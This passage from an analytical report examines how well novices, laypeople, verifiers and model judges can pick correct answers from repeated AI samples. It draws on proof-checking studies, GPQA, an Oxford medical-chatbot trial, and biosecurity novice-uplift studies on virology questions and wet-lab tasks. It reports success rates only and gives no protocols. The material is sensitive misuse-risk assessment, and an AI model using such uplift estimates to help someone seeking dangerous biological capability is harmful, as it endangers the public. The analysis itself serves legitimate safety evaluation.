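Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so they aren't necessarily less useful to someone with a set of tests, but the tests contribute less to the result.

With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. That adjustment requires a set of answers already known to be right.

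### Research problems and the sciences

All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Research mathematics is a harder test of the objection because it usually lacks both an answer key and an easy check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so a simple program has no finished object to test. One way round this is to write the proof in formal language, which a program can check. An earlier project ran a proof-searching agent on 353 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that others had already translated into formal language, and it resolved nine. Without such a translation, a person or a model has to read the proof.

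Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how far models can reduce the number of proofs experts must read. They set each model-based filter to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs, then counted the invalid proofs it caught. On research-level problems, a filter using sixteen verdicts from one model caught 36% of invalid proofs. A two-stage method, in which the model first proposes specific errors and then checks each one separately, caught 58%. The gain supports the idea that checking can be easier than producing, since the same model was much better at assessing a specific alleged error than a whole proof.

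The two-stage filter has an h of at least 0.95 and an f of 0.42. If one candidate in twenty were valid, an expert using the filter would read about nine candidates per valid proof instead of twenty. A user with no expert to consult who acted on the first proof to pass would be right only about 11% of the time. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, a version with extra training caught 90% of the invalid proofs, and the expert would read only about three candidates per valid proof. The researchers deliberately used models that were weak for the task, which makes these figures pessimistic, but they also chose the cut-offs on the same proofs they tested, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

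The method did considerably better with frontier models. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, so the result is evidence that a model can catch subtle errors but can also approve flawed work.

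*QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research proofs, offers the best evidence that a model judge can replace an expert. A verifier built on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts who then reviewed those 17 accepted them all. If that record held up, a user could act on the verifier's approval without understanding the proof. But with only 17 cases, the result is statistically compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong.

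The results from proofs carry over best to tasks where the written answer contains everything needed to judge it. A sufficiently skilled reader can establish that a proof is valid by reading it, but whether an experiment will work also depends on materials, equipment and facts that may not be written down anywhere. A model judge can compare an experimental plan with the literature and find contradictions, but it can't observe the outcome.

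There is some evidence on model judges from science. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges of proposed laws agreed with five domain experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), the usual practice of asking a model for its verdict ranked scientific hypotheses less well than a score computed from the model's word probabilities. Models can also learn to predict results to some extent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known benchmark results, and they then predicted the better idea of a pair more accurately than frontier models did. That training depended on a large record of past outcomes, which many laboratory tasks lack.

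A judge's agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because choosing among answers to one question is harder than scoring answers to many different questions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed this with 5,000 everyday chat requests and four answers to each. The judge's scores had a moderate overall correlation with the reference scores (0.47), mostly because its scores tracked which requests tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing by score captured just 21% of the possible gain. In a separate test with two answers per request, having the judge compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%.

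Long outputs make selection harder still. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which gather evidence and reason over many steps. The judges picked out the sound version less reliably when it was set against four to seven flawed alternatives than against one. Some decline is inevitable with more alternatives, but it was steepest when judges had to compare the whole course of the work. Judging step by step is also risky. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in judging each step can compound over a long output unless the generator can go back and revise.

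A user who relies on a model judge also has to find out whether it is accurate on his task. Weaver needed a few questions with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples before using them. Anyone can take such examples for school maths from a textbook, but a novice in a specialised field would have to find published cases close enough to his own, ask an expert, or run trials himself.

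## Laypeople and non-specialists choosing among candidate answers

Users who can't check answers with a program or a model judge they trust must rely on their own judgement. Two experiments measured how well people do this on harmless subjects, one using science exam questions and the other everyday illnesses. Neither experiment was about repeated sampling, but in both, people often saw a right answer and didn't pick it.

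### One right answer among four

GPQA, the set of graduate science questions on which Weaver had mixed results, contains 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. David Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", so that a capable outsider couldn't find the answers by searching the web.

According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of model scores, specialists with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that came to light later. Highly skilled non-specialists, who had unrestricted web access and half an hour or more per question, got 34%. ai-radar.it's *GPQA* describes them as people with PhDs in adjacent fields, so they were far from ordinary laypeople. Guessing would have given 25%. (The figure of 81.3% for specialists, which labindex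 also lists, applies only to the 198 questions of the Diamond subset and shouldn't be set beside the 34%.)

Each question can stand in for a set of four samples, one of them right. The non-specialists accepted the right one 34% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 22% of the time on average. That makes h/f about 1.5, the same as for the invented novice. For the specialists, the rates were 65% and about 12%, a ratio of 5.6, which is well below the invented expert's 40.

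How these scores extend to a larger set of samples depends on how people chose their answers. If the non-specialists leaned slightly towards the right option on every question, the ratio of 1.5 carries over and the formula for accepted answers applies. They may instead have found the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest, which would also give 34%. A person who has found the answer can pick it out of a hundred samples as easily as out of four. The last two columns show both possibilities for a hundred samples of which five are right.

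| Who chooses | GPQA accuracy | h/f | Right pick from 100, if the ratio holds | Right pick from 100, if people know or guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 25% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Non-specialists | 34% | 1.5 | 8% | 16% |
| Specialists | 65% | 5.6 | 23% | 56% |

Both readings are probably partly right, and we can't tell from accuracy on four options how much each contributes. On either reading, the non-specialists do badly and the specialists do about three times as well.

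GPQA scores reflect problem-solving as well as recognition. Someone who works out the answer before looking at the options also gets the question right, so the 34% includes any questions the non-specialists could solve for themselves. The test compares people who could often solve the questions with people who mostly couldn't. It therefore provides little evidence about users who can recognise an answer they couldn't have produced.

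GPQA questions are also unusually hard to judge, because their writers were trying to stump clever people who had a search engine. Nobody designs a model's wrong answers to fool the reader, and some will contain errors that the reader could catch with a textbook. But a GPQA question always includes exactly one right answer, while a user's samples may all be wrong.

Unlike exam options, a model's answers also usually come with explanations, which might help people judge them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested this by having people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct.

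That 2024 paper measured the average gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy, and found that the standard explanations did not enable people to judge which answers were right. Many participants were highly confident in answers to questions that the models often got wrong. The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but the explanations did not convey that confidence to readers. These were older models, and newer ones may give better explanations or merely more persuasive ones.

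Results for medical advice are similar. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants rated the model's accurate answers above the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. They may therefore have had some sense of which model answers were better, but their ratings of the inaccurate ones suggest a high false-acceptance rate.

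### A right condition named but not chosen

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tracked whether correct answers from the model carried through to the user's final decision. Their Oxford-led randomised trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three groups each used a chatbot built on one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

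Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. A response counted as right if it named at least one condition on the list.

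The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the real conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Model | Model alone names a relevant condition | A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | User's final answer contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

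A correct condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but final answers included one at most about half as often. The gap arose because users didn't choose correct answers the chatbot had offered. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. On the level of care, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while all four groups of people were right around 43% of the time.

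The models' 94.9% average when tested alone is a kind of coverage, because a reply counted as correct if any condition in it was right. In conversations with users, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Even in a single conversation, then, users had to pick out the correct conditions from the suggestions, a smaller version of choosing among many samples.

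Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those conditions were correct. Going from 34.0% to 38.7% multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while blind selection would leave them unchanged. This is only a rough estimate of h/f, because some listed conditions may have come from the user's own knowledge. If it's about right, these laypeople chose even less well than the non-specialists on GPQA. With more conversations, more users would have been offered a correct condition, but the conditions they accepted wouldn't have been much more reliable.

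One of the researchers writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they came to summarise. That part of the loss had nothing to do with judgement, and a more careful user could avoid it by taking notes. But if users had forgotten conditions at random and judged the rest well, the share of correct ones on their lists should have risen well above 34%, and it hardly moved.

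The scoring also didn't penalize wrong conditions, so a user who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% without choosing among them. The 38.7% figure is more relevant when testing each answer is expensive.

In the transcripts, users judged the chatbot's answers in different ways. Two seem to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back a fact and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested, which is a real check that takes no medical training. A few users also steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. So some laypeople have decent ways to verify answers, even if the average participant gained little from them.

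### Facts the model never received

The fall from 94.9% to about 69% happened before users had to choose among candidate answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on an incidental phrase or adding wrong suggestions to a correct answer after the user gave more detail.

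Small differences in how users worded their symptoms could greatly change the chatbot's advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes two users whose scenario was bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a darkened room.

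*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between medical benchmarks, which give the model an already organized case, and consultations in which patients have to decide which facts to mention. The paper also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

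This failure needs a different remedy from failed selection. If the user leaves out the decisive symptom, all hundred samples will be generated without it, and even an excellent judge may find no right answer among them. By a rough calculation, poor selection was still the larger of the two losses in this trial. With perfect selection and the same incomplete descriptions, about 69% of users would have named a relevant condition. With complete descriptions and the same poor selection, at most about 48% would have, close to the control group's rate without a chatbot.

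How much the missing facts matter for misuse depends on the request. A general question with a textbook answer needs little description. Someone asking why his own attempt failed is much more like the patient, because he has to notice and report the detail that explains the failure.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, told to act as someone with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a given scenario didn't predict real people's scores on it. A language model told to act like a novice is evidently a poor substitute for one. The simulated patients' higher success rate also suggests that some participants might have done better to let a second model write their final answer, much as a model judge can replace a human one on maths problems.

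### Determined users and newer models

The participants were paid £2.25 each and were considering invented symptoms. Ethan Goh of Stanford University says in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may behave differently when the question concerns their own health. A determined misuser has even stronger motives. He can reread every answer, check it against other sources and come back the next day, which should make him a better judge than someone finishing an online task.

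His subject would probably be less familiar, however. The scenarios covered common conditions whose symptoms many people know, and Bean and colleagues caution that results might differ for rare ones. Familiarity also helps explain why the control group did so well. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that laypeople chose the right level of care 47–62% of the time and language models 58–76%. With ranges that close, even a user who always followed the model would gain only modestly. There is more room for uplift on a task that laypeople can't do at all, but they would also have less knowledge to judge the answers with.

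People seem to want to make the final choice themselves. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found through interviews that users let the technology gather and analyze much of the information, but combine it and decide for themselves. As long as users behave this way, better models won't remove the selection step, though they could make it easier.

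All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that its current models are significantly better at health questions. A newer model might ask about symptoms the user left out, which would reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions. It might also name one condition where the older models named two or three, and if that condition were nearly always right, the user would not have to choose. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users, and the researcher writing in Business Standard says triage studies of newer versions suggest that the same problems remain.

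No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models yet. Recent studies have tended to grade the models' answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but didn't have patients decide which answers to believe. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, though all three models sometimes made major safety errors.

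A study of 98 real patients at a clinic in Boston comes closer to ordinary use. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a chatbot gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses before an appointment, and that its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. But doctors watched the conversations and received the transcripts, and the patients then saw a doctor, who could choose among the diagnoses for them. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company funded it.

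A Chinese trial has a more useful design for measuring selection than the Oxford trial, whose participants answered only once. In Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants first answer a medical question unaided, then answer it again after consulting either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Researchers can therefore count how many people abandon a wrong answer after consulting the model and how many abandon a right one.

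## Novices answering biosecurity questions with several models

The volunteers in the Oxford trial judged answers about familiar illnesses and had little reason to try hard. A study from February 2026 gave novices a subject they didn't know, at least an hour and a half for each question, and several models whose answers they could compare. The novices did far better than people who had only the internet. But on most of the tests they did worse than the models alone, so they would often have scored higher by copying a model's answer without reading it.

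### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people who were novices in biology, judging by their own accounts of their backgrounds. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both research and weapons, and "in silico" means that all the work was done on a computer. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley.

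Ten participants came from outside science and engineering, and most had degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions from six task sets, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task from the remaining two sets, either with models or without.

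The time limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the sets, four hours on a fifth and six hours on a sixth. The longest coding task allowed 13 hours. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best guess and how confident they were in it. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. The other group could consult OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, including Claude Opus 4 from about halfway through the study. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and spread the rest widely among the other models.

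Using several models gave participants a kind of repeated sampling. A participant who put one question to three models had three candidate answers and had to decide which to believe. Zhang and colleagues chose this design partly because most earlier studies offered only one model, so researchers couldn't observe how people check one model against another.

### An odds ratio of 4.16

The main result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices without, where 4.16 is an odds ratio. In the adjusted estimates, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A 5% chance of being right means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. The ratio of accuracies, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift, is about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with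 models, given the same 5% baseline.

Raw scores on the main question sets were higher than the adjusted estimate. Zhang and colleagues quote the averages of these raw scores when they compare the groups.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
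| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Each question in the first three sets lists several statements, typically between four and ten, and an answer counts as right only if it marks every true statement and no false one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement questions. The unaided novices, who were the kind of user the strong form of the claim describes, scored 5.1% on the virology test, which is therefore not clearly better than guessing.

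The format also magnifies small differences in judgement. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 5.1% would mean judging 55% of statements correctly, and a score of 27.7% would mean 77%.

The novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert baseline. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90. The result doesn't show that a novice with a model beats an expert who also has one.

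Results on the coding tasks were mixed. Models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8% on one task, while everyone in both groups scored zero on another. On the longest task, where every participant received the key research paper, the group without models averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the models' advantage because participants could read the information they needed instead of searching for it. If so, part of the gain elsewhere came from models finding the relevant facts, and people who already have a reliable source would gain less.

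*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, takes the study as evidence about reasoning, planning and retrieving knowledge, and treats physical laboratory work as a separate barrier.

### How the novices checked the answers

Participants described how they had worked, and a language model categorized their descriptions without knowing which group each person was in. By this count, 83.1% of those with models tried to verify something in a model's answer, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages can't be shares of 57 people but fit shares of 77, so each participant probably counts once for every task set they worked on with models.

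The category covers anyone who mentioned a cross-check, whether or not it caught a mistake, so it doesn't show how often verification succeeded. Some of the checks were sensible. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and did outside research to settle it. Another, working on the molecular biology test, had a model describe a procedure and then looked for each answer option in the description. Others had weaker methods. One was reassured because the models mostly gave similar answers, and one said that when stuck he either relied on the model or moved on.

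Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found that model judges do. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of a similar error. When a person's evidence overlaps with the AI's and she treats the two as independent, she counts the shared part twice, and the pair can end up less accurate than she would have been alone. A novice who has just learned the subject from a model and then finds that he agrees with it is an extreme case of this overlap.

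The confidence ratings give a rough idea of how well the novices could judge their final answers. Among participants who said they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. The models improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but they also made people more confident at every half-hourly check, and most ratings were near the top of the scale.

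How much ability to tell right answers from wrong ones that 45% reflects depends on the baseline. The aided novices averaged 33% on the five question sets in the table. Compared with that average, full confidence multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.7, close to the 1.5 for non-specialists on GPQA. Compared with the adjusted estimate of 17%, it multiplied them by about 4. Even the lower figure may overstate the novices' ability to pick out right answers, because they may have been surer about easier questions. The scores of Landesberg's model judges had the same weakness.

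### Why inability to judge isn't enough of an explanation

An inability to recognise the better answer does not easily explain why the novices scored below the models. Someone picking blindly from several models' answers would be right as often as the average model, and the novices beat the average model on no more than three of the task sets.

The novices scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, almost exactly what blind picking among the models' answers would give, since the average model scored 41.1%. Blind picking also explains why people who rely on whichever model they happen to open will do worse than the best model. Choosing the best model is also a selection problem, but it is easier than judging a virology answer because anyone can look up published test scores.

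Choosing at random among the models' answers would not explain a score below the average model. Either the novices chose wrong answers over right ones more often than they would have by chance, or they replaced good answers with their own, or they got worse answers from the models than the researchers did.

Judging worse than chance seems the least likely of these, at least as a general tendency. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two candidate answers on questions where the model was unsure. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Treating those as the hit rate and the false-acceptance rate gives h/f of about 1.3. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions, or 38%, so an adopted suggestion would be right about 43% of the time. People judged badly, which is good evidence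 that they often can't recognise a right answer, but they did slightly better than a blind pick.

### When a poor filter is worse than none

The second explanation is that the novices trusted the models too little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a person would be right with probability a on his own, and the model is right with probability p. He sees the model's answer and either follows it or keeps his own. With h and f as before, and if his mistakes and the model's are independent, his final accuracy is

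ap + a(1 − p)(1 − f) + (1 − a)ph

The first term covers cases where the novice and the model are both right. In the second, the novice is right, the model is wrong, and he keeps his own answer. In the third, he is wrong, the model is right, and he follows it.

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the aided novices scored 25.3%. If the novices would have scored 5% unaided, the formula puts h between 43% and 49%, whatever the value of f. By this estimate, the novices used fewer than half of the right answers that a model could have given them. If they had copied every answer, right or wrong, they would have scored 49.2%.

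A novice who filtered the model's answers could in principle outscore one who copied them all, but only with a very accurate filter. Even if he rejected every wrong answer, he would need to accept about 95% of the right ones just to match the novice who copied. Rejecting a wrong answer helps him only if his own answer is right, which happens one time in twenty, while rejecting a right answer almost always means he gets the question wrong. The share of right answers he must accept rises with the model's accuracy, p, and would exceed 99% if the model were right 90% of the time.

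A novice can spoil a correct answer without rejecting all of it. If he starts with fully correct answers to questions with five statements each, and changes each statement with a probability of 13%, he will spoil about half of the answers, though each change may look like a small correction.

Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that under-reliance may partly explain why aided novices did worse than the models alone. Deferring may not have caused the higher scores, since people may have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models. The association may also depend on the task. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants who used models more did not do better.

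*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also found evidence of under-reliance in another setting, where teams answered questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them, and dropped a right answer for wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The first rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. Someone who consults several models is more likely to find one that agrees with them, so having more models could strengthen a wrong belief.

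The same experiment suggests that the two explanations overlap. Understanding of the question and coherent reasoning in the AI's explanation best predicted whether the AI was right, but more superficial features, such as quotations, best predicted whether people relied on it. People who judge by such features will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, which an observer could describe as too little trust or as poor recognition. The most skilled teams also tended to rely on the AI too little and the weakest too much, while teams in the middle had the best balance.

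### When human review does help

The novices' results don't imply that human filtering always lowers accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* presents a theory in which the human-AI team, the person alone or the AI alone can be the most accurate, depending on the case. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI, but also studies with large gains.

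*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports one such gain. Default judgments are rulings against a party who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check whether a case meets a list of requirements. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers with the AI's help generally did better than either the AI or unassisted reviewers. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from following its right recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. So people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are if they can spot its mistakes. The reviewers could presumably compare a recommendation with the documents in the case, whereas a novice with a virology question has to find the relevant evidence and then understand it.

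The biology novices' own work, such as continued questioning, comparing models and looking things up, also apparently improved their answers, although the final answers still fell short of what a model alone could produce. On most task sets, the scores of participants with models rose over the course of a session, while the control group's barely changed. If pasting in the question and copying the answer had been the best strategy, the later half-hours should not have raised scores. Participants with models were also more likely to find and correct a serious mistake, by an estimated 37 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 67).

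Novices working with models most clearly outperformed the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The aided novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

The evidence that participants outperformed the best model is thin. There were 18 questions with one participant each, and the participants' score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. The best model's score corresponds to about four, so the difference is about one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants found questions from it posted in full online. Participants had up to four hours and could search the web, while Zhang and colleagues tested the models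 by giving them the questions directly. The comparison with the average model is more convincing, but even there the extra information could explain much of the gain.

### Rejecting an answer and drawing another

The case for deferring to a model depends on what the user does after rejecting an answer. In the formula from *Beyond AI advice*, the user goes back to their own answer, which for a novice is nearly always wrong, but with repeated sampling they can ask for another answer instead.

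Suppose a model is right 49% of the time, a novice working alone is right 5% of the time, and he accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If he copies the model, he scores 49%. If he uses his own answer whenever he rejects the model's, he scores about 41%, so filtering lowers his score even though he is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If he instead draws new samples until he accepts one, the accepted answer is right about 66% of the time. His judgement is the same, but when he rejects a right answer, he now draws another sample instead of using his own answer, which is usually wrong.

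The 66% assumes independent samples, so he gains much less if the model keeps repeating the same answer. But the calculation shows that the novices wouldn't necessarily lose as much with a hundred samples as they did in this study. A user who rejects answers too readily can do badly with one answer but fairly well with many, as long as he replaces each answer he rejects with another from the model.

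In a risk assessment, the aided novices' average is a poor upper estimate of what a novice could achieve, because a novice can get the model's own score on this kind of question by copying its answer, without being able to verify it. The models' scores are also more relevant to a misuser who learns from experience that his corrections tend to make the answers worse.

### What the study leaves open

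The study didn't measure how often a right answer appeared on a participant's screen, which Bean and colleagues did measure for their patients. Without that figure, we can't tell from the hit rate of 43–49% calculated above how many of the missing right answers novices saw and rejected, and how many they never obtained.

The second possibility is serious because participants and researchers asked the models different things. The researchers gave each model the whole question in a standard format. Participants wrote their own requests, and some asked about single facts or left out the answer options. One person working on Humanity's Last Exam noticed that the models gave different answers depending on whether he included the options. Better judgement or greater trust would not make up for a badly put question, as with the Oxford volunteers who left out symptoms. Zhang and colleagues describe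 users as failing to draw out the models' best contributions, which fits this explanation and under-reliance equally well.

Participants also weren't asked to sample many answers to the same question. They could consult several models repeatedly, but each follow-up question drew on the conversation so far, so the replies were very different from independent attempts at the same request. The results therefore can't show how h or f would change as the number of candidates grew.

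Only ten people produced all the results on the six question sets, usually two per question, so one unusually careful or careless person could noticeably shift an average. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they were novices in biology but not in getting answers from a model. Most participants on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Someone intending misuse might prepare less well than these participants or try much harder.

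The question format made the task easier than real misuse in one respect and harder in another. Most sets gave participants a list of options that included the truth, which a misuser wouldn't have. A participant in the control group said he concentrated on the options because eliminating wrong ones was much easier than finding the right one. But the strict scoring gave no credit to an answer with one wrong statement, while a real user could sometimes get by with a mostly right answer.

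The researchers already have data that could settle some of this. Their platform logged participants' queries to the models, except for the long research reports, which participants submitted separately. Searching those records for correct answers could show how often novices received one but didn't use it, as in the Oxford trial. A study would need another arm, in which novices submit a model's answer unchanged, to test whether they would have done better by deferring.

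## Novices in a laboratory with unlimited attempts

A novice in a laboratory can test whether his answer works, which he can't do when answering questions on a screen. In a trial in the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit that tests AI models in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with unlimited attempts at each task. Half could use AI models as well as the internet. Only nine people, four with models and five without, completed the main sequence of tasks.

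### How the trial worked

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some of the theory. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group.

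The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions and had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate.

Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out a procedure, find the right equipment and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They couldn't ask staff or anyone outside for technical help. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

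Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used a model, although the participants did.

### Success rates and statistical power

In the table below, "attempts" means the median number of attempts it took to succeed.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Attempts, internet only | Attempts, with models |
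|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Core sequence (all three) | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

Hong and colleagues had chosen the core sequence in advance as the primary outcome. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a large decrease and a large increase in success. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its success rate above the internet group's.

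Cell culture showed the largest gain in percentage points, but the gain was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

The trial had too few successes to settle the main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core sequence, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to about 17% success, about a quarter of the time.

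Outside forecasters had also expected more successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

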